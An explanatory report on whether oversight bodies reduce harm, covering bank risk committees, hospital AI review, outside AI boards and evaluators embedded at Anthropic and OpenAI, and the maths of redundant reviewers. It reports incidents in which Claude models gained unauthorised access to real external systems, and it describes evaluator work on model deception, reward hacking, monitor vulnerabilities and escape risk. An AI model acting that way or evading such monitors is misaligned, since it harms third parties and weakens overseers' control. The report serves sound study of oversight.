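Banks with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis. A score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and higher profits. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the study allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many.

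### Did the risk officers make the banks cautious?

A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk officer, who would get the credit for caution the bank already had. But a bank that plans to take big risks may strengthen its controls first, which would hide some of their benefit.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways around this problem. They compared each year's tail risk with the previous year's index, so that a bank's reaction to this year's losses couldn't produce the result. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of any fixed trait. But neither comparison accounts for the possibility that a bank that had just had a bad scare might hire a stronger risk officer and cut its risky lending at the same time.

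They therefore looked for something that would change a bank's risk management without directly changing its risk. They chose the average rise in the index at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia had caused heavy losses. A bank doesn't control what its peers do, so the part of its index that their average rise predicts shouldn't reflect a change in its own attitude to risk. Using only that part, they still found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk functions.

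The method is clever but has two weaknesses. Congress loosened the restrictions on banks' other financial business in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways, so peers' choices could be related to a bank's own later risk. The prediction was also fairly weak in the analysis covering 2001 to 2010, with a test statistic of 9.24, slightly below the 10 that economists often use as a rule of thumb. Stronger controls also went with lower risk in a further test that used each bank's history to allow for risk and controls affecting each other.

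The study also found that banks with the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that a fairly fixed business model shapes both a bank's risk and its controls, which makes the bank's character hard to dismiss as an explanation. They conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain all of their findings, a more cautious claim than saying that the risk functions caused them.

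It is even less clear whether the officer or the committee deserves the credit. When the study examined them separately, the committee's experience and activity accounted for most of the lower tail risk in the crisis, while the officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits. Over the whole period, neither had a statistically significant link with tail risk once each bank was compared with itself. In an earlier version by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), which covered 74 banks and a shorter period, the officer's pay was associated with lower overall risk in the crisis years, but the committee's quality was not. The two versions measured risk differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an organisation can't rely on this study to choose between a strong officer and a strong committee.

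### A law that required committees

After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Because the requirements depended on size, researchers had a chance to separate the effect of having a committee from the effect of being the kind of bank that would choose one.

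*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich, found no evidence that either a committee or an officer affected bank risk. The study compared how risk changed at banks that had to adopt a committee or officer with how it changed at other banks. It also compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike in most other ways.

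*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. But the law changed many things at once, and the fall was unrelated to the new committees and officers. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the committees and officers reduced risk.

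The finding on officers rests on less evidence than the finding on committees. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) found too few banks with assets between $20 billion and $80 billion, on either side of the officer threshold, to use the second method. The results for committees come partly from banks with assets near $10 billion, so they may not apply to the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Where the study found no evidence of an effect, there may still be one too small for it to detect.

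Large banks have had bad losses despite having both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. JPMorgan Chase had both when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). But one bank's loss can't show how many other losses these safeguards prevented.

Lower risk may also be the wrong measure of a good committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, argue that a good committee makes sure the bank's risk figures are reliable. A board that trusts its figures might reasonably take more risk, just as a hospital might use an AI model more widely after testing it well. A better measure would be whether the bank takes risks that aren't worth taking, but that is much harder to observe than a falling share price.

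Both bodies of research can be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how expert and active a committee was and how much standing the risk officer had, while the law required banks to have a committee and an officer. A bank that didn't want a risk committee could comply by appointing one that did little. The study of the law is the better guide for a government deciding whether to require committees, because it tests the effect of requiring them.

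### Do hospital committees lead to more testing?

Hospitals use predictive AI for tasks such as estimating which patients are likely to get worse. A model that worked well where its developer trained it may work less well on another hospital's patients. The observational study *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* identifies limited testing on local data as a notable gap in hospitals' practice.

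Two reviews report that hospitals check their AI models for bias less often than for accuracy, though the size of the gap varies by survey. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites surveys in which between 53 and 71 per cent of hospitals checked for accuracy and between 44 and 57 per cent checked for bias. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* puts the shares at about two-thirds and one-half. Some of these figures cover only hospitals that had adopted AI, which may explain part of the variation.

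*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses a survey in which hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI models they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. The researchers recorded whether each hospital did each kind of evaluation for "most or all" of its models, so a hospital could meet that standard and still have skipped its most dangerous model. The answers are also self-reported, and hospitals may count anything from a week's careful study to a glance at the supplier's report as an evaluation.

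These testing rates don't show whether committees lead to more testing. To find out, researchers would have to compare hospitals with and without an AI governance committee, allowing for differences in money and staff. Those differences probably matter, because the maturity-model review describes interviews at academic medical centres that found arrangements ranging from "well-defined" to "interpersonal", depending on the resources available.

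The surveys also don't measure patient outcomes. Suppose a hospital confirms that a model flags 80 per cent of the patients who later deteriorate. Those patients may be no better off if nurses were already watching them closely. To show a benefit, the hospital would have to compare deaths, emergency transfers or missed diagnoses with and without the model, and then establish that the committee's review had improved the result.

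### How far the results carry over to AI

The three fields differ in ways that affect how much an AI committee can learn from them.

| | Can the body refuse? | Who supplies its information? | How often does its subject change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | Yes, before research begins | Mainly the researchers who want approval | Seldom without a new request to the board |
| Bank risk committees | They oversee policies and limits, not each trade | Risk staff and managers, with accounts and market prices as a check | Daily |
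| Hospital AI committees | Varies by hospital | Developers, and local staff where the hospital runs its own tests | Whenever the developer updates the model or the patients change |

The ethics boards' experience is most relevant to bodies such as the FBI's AI Ethics Council, which must approve a project before it moves beyond research. It suggests that the power to refuse a project is useful but doesn't ensure that reviewers ask about the most serious risks or know enough to decide. Federal inspectors found that some boards had approved research without enough information about the risks to participants. An AI committee that relies on a supplier's summary has much the same problem.

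Approval before launch also works better for a study than for an AI model. Researchers normally have to go back to the board before changing a study's written plan, but a supplier can update a model overnight. If each review took two months, as it did for the project in Patel's study, and the supplier released a new version every month, each version would be replaced before the committee finished reviewing it. The committee could review only major changes, but someone would still have to test every version to find out which changes were major.

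Banks are a better model for that kind of continuous supervision. Their committees receive regular figures on risks that change every day, and the share price or unpaid loans eventually show whether those figures were too optimistic. Most AI committees have no such check. Ellul and Yerramilli's favourable result therefore applies best to organisations where a senior official has staff who measure the system's errors independently of the people who built it. It provides little support for a committee that meets often to discuss the project team's own presentations.

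The finding on the Dodd-Frank Act is the most directly relevant to government policy, because OMB also required every large US agency to convene an AI governance board, whether or not it saw a need for one. The banks' experience is a reason to doubt that such a rule reduces harm by itself. But banks already had audit committees, examiners and decades of practice in measuring risk, so one more committee may have had little to add. An agency that has never listed or tested its AI systems has more to gain, provided its board gets someone to do both.

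## Do outside boards change what AI companies and police forces do?

Several companies and police forces have invited outsiders to oversee their AI without being legally required to, unlike banks, which the Dodd-Frank Act forced to set up risk committees. An organization that creates its own board can often decide what the board sees and when to dissolve it. The table compares these bodies, along with one city task force and the outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026.

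| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can decide | Whether it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, as it never met | Nothing; it would have advised | Google planned a summary of its discussions |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | Nothing; it advised | Yes |
| New York City's task force, 2018–2019 | The mayor | What city agencies agreed to share | Nothing; it recommended | One final report |
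| West Midlands Police's data ethics committee | The police and crime commissioner, with the force | Proposals from the force's data scientists | Nothing; it advises | Yes, including minutes |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board's trustees; Meta helped choose the first members | Case files and answers from Meta | Whether individual posts stay up | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's safety assessments | Whether to halt a model's release | Its proceedings are confidential |
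| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Company information, with notice of some major decisions | Who sits on part of the company's board | Anthropic announces the trust's appointments |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Nothing | Yes, with some redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses the organisations | Agreed models and records | Nothing | Yes, with redactions and other limits |

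### Two bodies that learned almost nothing

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member soon declined the seat. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April.

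Google's council provides little evidence about whether outside advice works, because it never gave any. It does show how much the choice of members matters. Google had picked them without a process that its staff or the public accepted, and it had no rule for settling a dispute over one of them.

A New York City law of January 2018 required the mayor to appoint a task force to study automated decision systems, the software that agencies use for tasks such as assigning school places or deciding where to send inspectors. The task force had to recommend, among other things, how the city could find out whether a system harmed some groups more than others. But the law didn't require agencies to hand over proprietary information, or information whose disclosure might interfere with police work.

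In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that the task force, which had been asked to write rules for algorithms, still had no details of the systems that agencies were using. Its report that November made general recommendations, and the mayor responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. It is hard to say whether the task force also led to a change in any algorithm, since its members had so few to discuss.

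### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Critics often say that advisory boards exist to improve their host's reputation. A company can list respected professors on its website, ask them about harmless matters and ignore them on the rest. Google's council fits this description fairly well, at least in its effects. The criticism is harder to apply to Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras.

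Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. The company's policy matched the board's advice on a commercially important product, but the advice may not have changed the policy, because face recognition was performing badly on moving cameras and San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology a month earlier. The commitment had no legal force, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

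Axon and its board split openly over Taser drones. In spring 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of drones that could fire a Taser, for police to use where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. On 2 June, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon went much further than the plan the board had rejected, announcing that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools, with a network of cameras to guide them.

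Nine board members decided to resign. On 5 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said the company was pausing the project and that he regretted that some members had withdrawn. The nine published their resignation statement the next day.

In its statement, the board told the public about the earlier vote, revealing that Axon had gone ahead against the advice of its own experts. A board set up purely for reputation would be expected to keep quiet. Probably the best reply to the critics is that advisers who are free to speak can make a disagreement public, so that the company has to defend its decision, even though they can't stop a product.

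The resignations don't fully explain why Axon paused its plan for armed drones in schools. The company was also facing widespread criticism from people who had never heard of its ethics board, and the plan would have been controversial anyway. Resigning is also a form of pressure that board members can use only once. After June 2022, the nine critics who knew most about Axon's plans no longer advised the company, which went on to set up a new advisory council.

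### A police committee that publishes its minutes

West Midlands Police serves Birmingham and the surrounding area. In 2019 the force and the elected police and crime commissioner set up a committee of outside specialists to review the force's data science projects. The committee only advises, like New South Wales's AI Review Committee, but it publishes its papers and minutes.

Its best-known case is a model called Most Serious Violence, part of a Home Office-funded project that West Midlands Police led for several forces. The model was supposed to predict which people already known to the police would commit a serious offence with a gun or knife. Its developers reported accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but in 2020 they found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy fell below 20 per cent, so at least four in five of the model's flags would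 have been wrong.

The committee unanimously refused to support further development of the model in that form, and the project team stopped work on it. The developers had found the error themselves, but they had to report it to the committee, which gave a second opinion on whether the idea was still worth pursuing. *Wired* was also able to report the failure because the committee published its papers. Without them, the public might never have learned how a promising figure had come about.

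The case is still one of the clearest on record of work stopping after an outside AI committee said no. But the model was right less than a fifth of the time, which would have been hard to defend anywhere, and the developers might well have dropped it on their own.

Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues published a preliminary study of the committee in 2024. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee, so she knows its work unusually well, but the study is not fully independent. It covers how the review process operates and how it could improve, rather than the committee's effect on the public.

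A committee that reviews projects also can't watch how every officer uses ordinary office software. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, admitted to members of parliament that Microsoft's Copilot had invented a football match. The force had cited that match in intelligence used to support a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters. An officer could have caught the error by looking up the match, without an ethics panel.

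### Meta obeys on posts and chooses on policy

Meta's Oversight Board has far more formal power than these bodies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the board through a trust that the company can't empty at will. The board hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out the decision on each post unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on wider policy aren't binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

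By the end of 2025, the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had carried out about three-quarters of the recommendations, at least in part. That is a high rate for advice, but the count doesn't separate small changes from large ones.

The board's binding decisions cover a tiny part of what Meta does. In 2021, the board's first full year of decisions, users sent it more than a million appeals and it decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. The overturn rate doesn't show how often Meta gets things wrong, because the board picks difficult cases. Even if Meta obeys every ruling, most users will notice a difference only if the company also changes its general rules and systems.

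One such change involved AI. In October 2020 automated software removed an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed such pictures, and the company restored the post after the board selected the case. The board still ruled on it, and recommended that Meta improve its software's ability to recognise text laid over images, so that it would detect words such as "breast cancer". Meta later reported that, because of its improvements, an extra 2,500 posts had gone to human reviewers over 30 days in early 2023 instead of being removed automatically.

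The figure comes from Meta and doesn't show how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers then allowed, but few other AI oversight bodies can cite such a specific outcome.

Meta's Oversight Board has the final say on individual posts, but not on account suspensions or changes of policy. In June 2023 it ruled that Meta must remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board, which had learned of the changes at the same time as the public, complained that Meta had announced them hastily and had published no assessment of their effect on human rights.

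### Who can stop a model at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, a power most of these boards lack. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, Altman left the committee, and it became an independent group of directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay under the non-profit foundation and could still halt a release.

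In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used this power to stop or change a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When a committee seldom uses a strong veto, outsiders can't tell whether the veto prompts staff to fix problems before meetings or members don't want a fight with management.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trust selected the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

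These appointments changed who makes Anthropic's decisions, but they don't show whether any decision about a particular model came out differently. The trust has no right to approve or stop a model, and its influence depends on directors who get most of their information from management. Its power is also limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included that provision as a safeguard in case the experiment failed.

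Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both recently reported slowing reinforcement learning for safety reasons, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The incidents are enough to explain the slowdown, so only a record of the committee's or the trust's discussions could show that either body contributed to it.

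### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to do this with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

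EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic has given the six employees company equipment and a place to work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details but can't veto what they publish. The company says it made this arrangement because it can't make all of its safety evidence public, as some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders who have seen the evidence can at least tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions.

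OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose work differs considerably: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run.

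Goodfire's researchers, who study the internal workings of models, produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although they will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. The research may still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more quickly than a public report would, but it gives outsiders less to judge.

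Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, to assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designer wanted. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.

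OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. It may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that exist only inside the company. This last restriction covers some of the most important systems, because a company may use a new model for its own research long before releasing it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

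Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily inviting capable assessors, but considers the arrangement a retreat from Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. For example, Apollo Research can't publish something an OpenAI employee has said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

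Under the terms of the Transluce pilot, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This matters because the committee otherwise depends heavily on OpenAI's management for information, and Transluce has no authority to act on what it finds. If Transluce finds that a test misses deceptive behaviour, the committee will learn of it and can hold back the next release.

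### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for some time before its staff moved in. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults in their goals that it hadn't noticed. The report includes a review by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and not an outside reviewer. Anthropic did raise its overall rating of the risk from such misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

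Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but for a different main reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Someone who read only the company's conclusion would miss this difference, which matters because safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, whereas each better model reduces the margin of safety that comes from limited ability.

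METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. For the review, METR relied only on the internal report, so it checked Anthropic's reasoning without independently testing the models. METR wrote the review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

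A second disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company publicly called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

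The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

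Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's review may have had some influence. But Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it might have reached the same conclusion without the review.

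METR's reviews have more clearly changed Anthropic's documents. In March METR (2026) assessed two versions of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second. In May METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the company's February report on automated research. Even in the updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

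### A fourth incident

The most concrete result of outside review at Anthropic came about almost by accident. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

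Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

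Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because they had to prepare a complete file for somebody else. Prompting staff to find problems this way may be one of the more reliable benefits of outside review, and it doesn't require an especially clever reviewer. The Australian tax office might have noticed its missing assessments in the same way.

METR has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and it lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In March, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring. In October, another employee, working with a colleague from Redwood Research, found a number of new vulnerabilities at OpenAI. Evidently, one or two people can find faults that a company's own staff have missed in a few weeks of hostile testing. These findings count as an outcome only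 if the company then repairs the faults, which a second test could check.

### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. METR has acknowledged the ties. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it was auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight.

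The complaint about staff is becoming weaker, since METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. The complaint about authority is right, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report. The evidence on personal ties is mixed. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on how well the company's evidence supported its claims, which is evidence against the idea that friendship keeps the evaluators quiet, but it doesn't show what they would do if the company had much more at stake.

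Redaction is a more immediate problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence that it couldn't discuss. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. Much of what the team saw had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but other experts can't examine the evidence that was removed.

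The October review, by contrast, had no redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed all of it. Evaluators with deeper access may well learn more but be able to disclose less of it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict rests partly on personal judgement. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but METR's staff are still helping to work out what the rules should be. That work is easier when many researchers can debate the same data.

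The evaluators have similar worries about their own influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if companies give evaluators too little access or ignore their findings when making decisions. The right to publish offers some protection. Transluce will report any requests for access that OpenAI refuses, and if Anthropic sent METR's staff home, they could speak publicly about it, as Axon's nine advisers did about their own dispute.

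But Axon's advisers objected to an armed drone in a school, which people could easily picture and judge. An evaluator who resigned over a confidential training record would be asking the public to take sides without seeing the evidence.

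## Does a second or third reviewer catch more errors?

OpenAI has given four outside assessors access, and at least three people review a photograph from a Queensland roadside camera before the driver gets a fine. The reason for adding reviewers is that one may catch a fault another missed. How much each extra reviewer adds depends largely on whether they have different information and whether everyone still checks carefully when others are checking too.

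### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose a reviewer has a probability p of catching a particular fault, whatever the other reviewers do or find. Each reviewer misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one catches it is

detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 60 per cent chance of catching a fault, two reviewers will catch it 84 per cent of the time and three will catch it 93.6 per cent of the time. The second reviewer adds 24 percentage points, the third adds 9.6, and a fourth would add about 3.8.

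The political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case for applying this reasoning to government. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot could use other features of the plane to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which specialists in public administration generally regarded as waste, could make a government more reliable than any of its parts. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* quotes a later example of Landau's in which one system fails once in 100 times, two independent systems fail together once in 10,000 times, and three once in a million.

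Landau also valued duplication as a way to discover mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes a passage arguing that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" couldn't detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. An AI committee gets this benefit when two groups assess the same model separately and reach different findings, because somebody then has to ask why. The benefit largely disappears if the second group reads the first group's conclusions before starting.

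So the overlapping federal AI groups on GAO's list might not have troubled Landau, but the argument for redundancy works best for programmes that do a job themselves. If food stamps fail to reach a poor family, a tax credit may still help. A second oversight body can't repair a model directly, because somebody has to act on what it finds. Landau didn't claim that redundancy always works, and the impressive figures hold only if the failures are independent.

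### Faults that nobody can see

Reviewers of AI systems are rarely independent, since they usually read the same papers. Let c be the probability that a fault lies in a shared blind spot, where no reviewer can find it however hard they look. The formula becomes

detection = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The table shows what happens if three faults in ten are of this kind.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot, c = 0.3 |
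|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 42% |
| 2 | 84% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 65.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 69.99% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the share of errors caught above 70 per cent, because the other 30 per cent are errors that no reviewer can see. The invented benefits model had a fault of this kind, which nobody could see from the monthly report.

A second reviewer helps much more if they have different information. Suppose the second reviewer works from the individual claims, and so has a 60 per cent chance of catching even the faults that the report hides. The pair then catch 84 per cent of the visible faults and 60 per cent of the hidden ones, or 76.8 per cent overall, which is more than ten people reading the report would catch.

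A second check may add little if it is prone to the same error as the first. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup failed in the same way a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. In another case, multiple engines failed on a Lockheed airliner because the same staff had checked all three and left the same seals out of each.

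The usual remedy is to have separate teams design the backups differently. Experiments suggest that this improves safety, but by less than true independence would. People with the same professional training tend to produce similar designs when given the same problem description. Two ethics panels drawn from the same university departments could easily reach similar conclusions for the same reason.

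Engineers can go further and give each backup a different input. Downer gives the example of navigators who check a satellite position against the ship's bearing to landmarks. In AI oversight, one person might review the error rates while another reads the complaints. Queensland's staff found the wrongly doubled demerit points in roughly this way, using records of offences rather than the photographs.

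### What happens when each relies on the others

The value of p may change as reviewers join, though the formulas so far assume that it stays the same. A lawyer with 50 files to read, who knows that a statistician and a privacy officer will also read one of them, may sensibly spend the afternoon on another.

Three reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer when each one's p falls below about 0.26. At that threshold, each of the three misses the fault 74 per cent of the time, so all three miss it about 40 per cent of the time, as often as the careful reviewer does. For two reviewers, the threshold is about 0.37. Shared blind spots don't change these thresholds, because they reduce the single reviewer's chance of catching the fault by the same proportion as the group's.

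In a famous experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found a bigger fall than the one from 0.6 to 0.26. They let people overhear what seemed to be a stranger having a seizure. *The AI Bystander Effect* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that 85 per cent intervened when they thought they were the only one listening, and 31 per cent when they thought four others could hear. If five bystanders each had an independent 31 per cent chance of helping, the victim would get help 84 per cent of the time, about the same as with one bystander. Committee members may hold back less than strangers do, because they have an assigned job and their names often appear in the minutes.

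*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows how adding a reviewer can lead each reviewer to make less effort, even when everyone cares about the result. In the model, each member of a team chooses how hard to look for an error. Members would rather avoid the effort of looking, but they all suffer a penalty if the whole team misses the error. When another member joins, the team becomes less likely to miss the error if everyone keeps looking as hard as before, so each member has less reason to look and makes less effort.

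Whether another reviewer makes the team better or worse depends on how quickly the work rises as each reviewer tries to miss fewer errors. If halving your own chance of missing an error always takes the same amount of extra work, and everyone works equally hard, the new member adds nothing. A single reviewer might catch 60 per cent of errors, while two would each catch 37 per cent and three would each catch 26 per cent, so the team would catch 60 per cent in every case. Extra members do help if each further halving takes more work than the last. That seems more realistic for a difficult review, since the last few errors are usually the hardest to find, but nobody has measured it for AI committees.

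Doran describes a model by another political scientist, Michael Ting, in which giving agencies duplicate tasks improved reliability only if each agency had a moderate chance of success and the work took little effort. Ting also found that a second agency may add nothing when both share the legislature's aims, because each can leave the work to the other. Competition is more useful when the agencies' aims differ from the legislature's.

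### Sagan's warning and how far it goes

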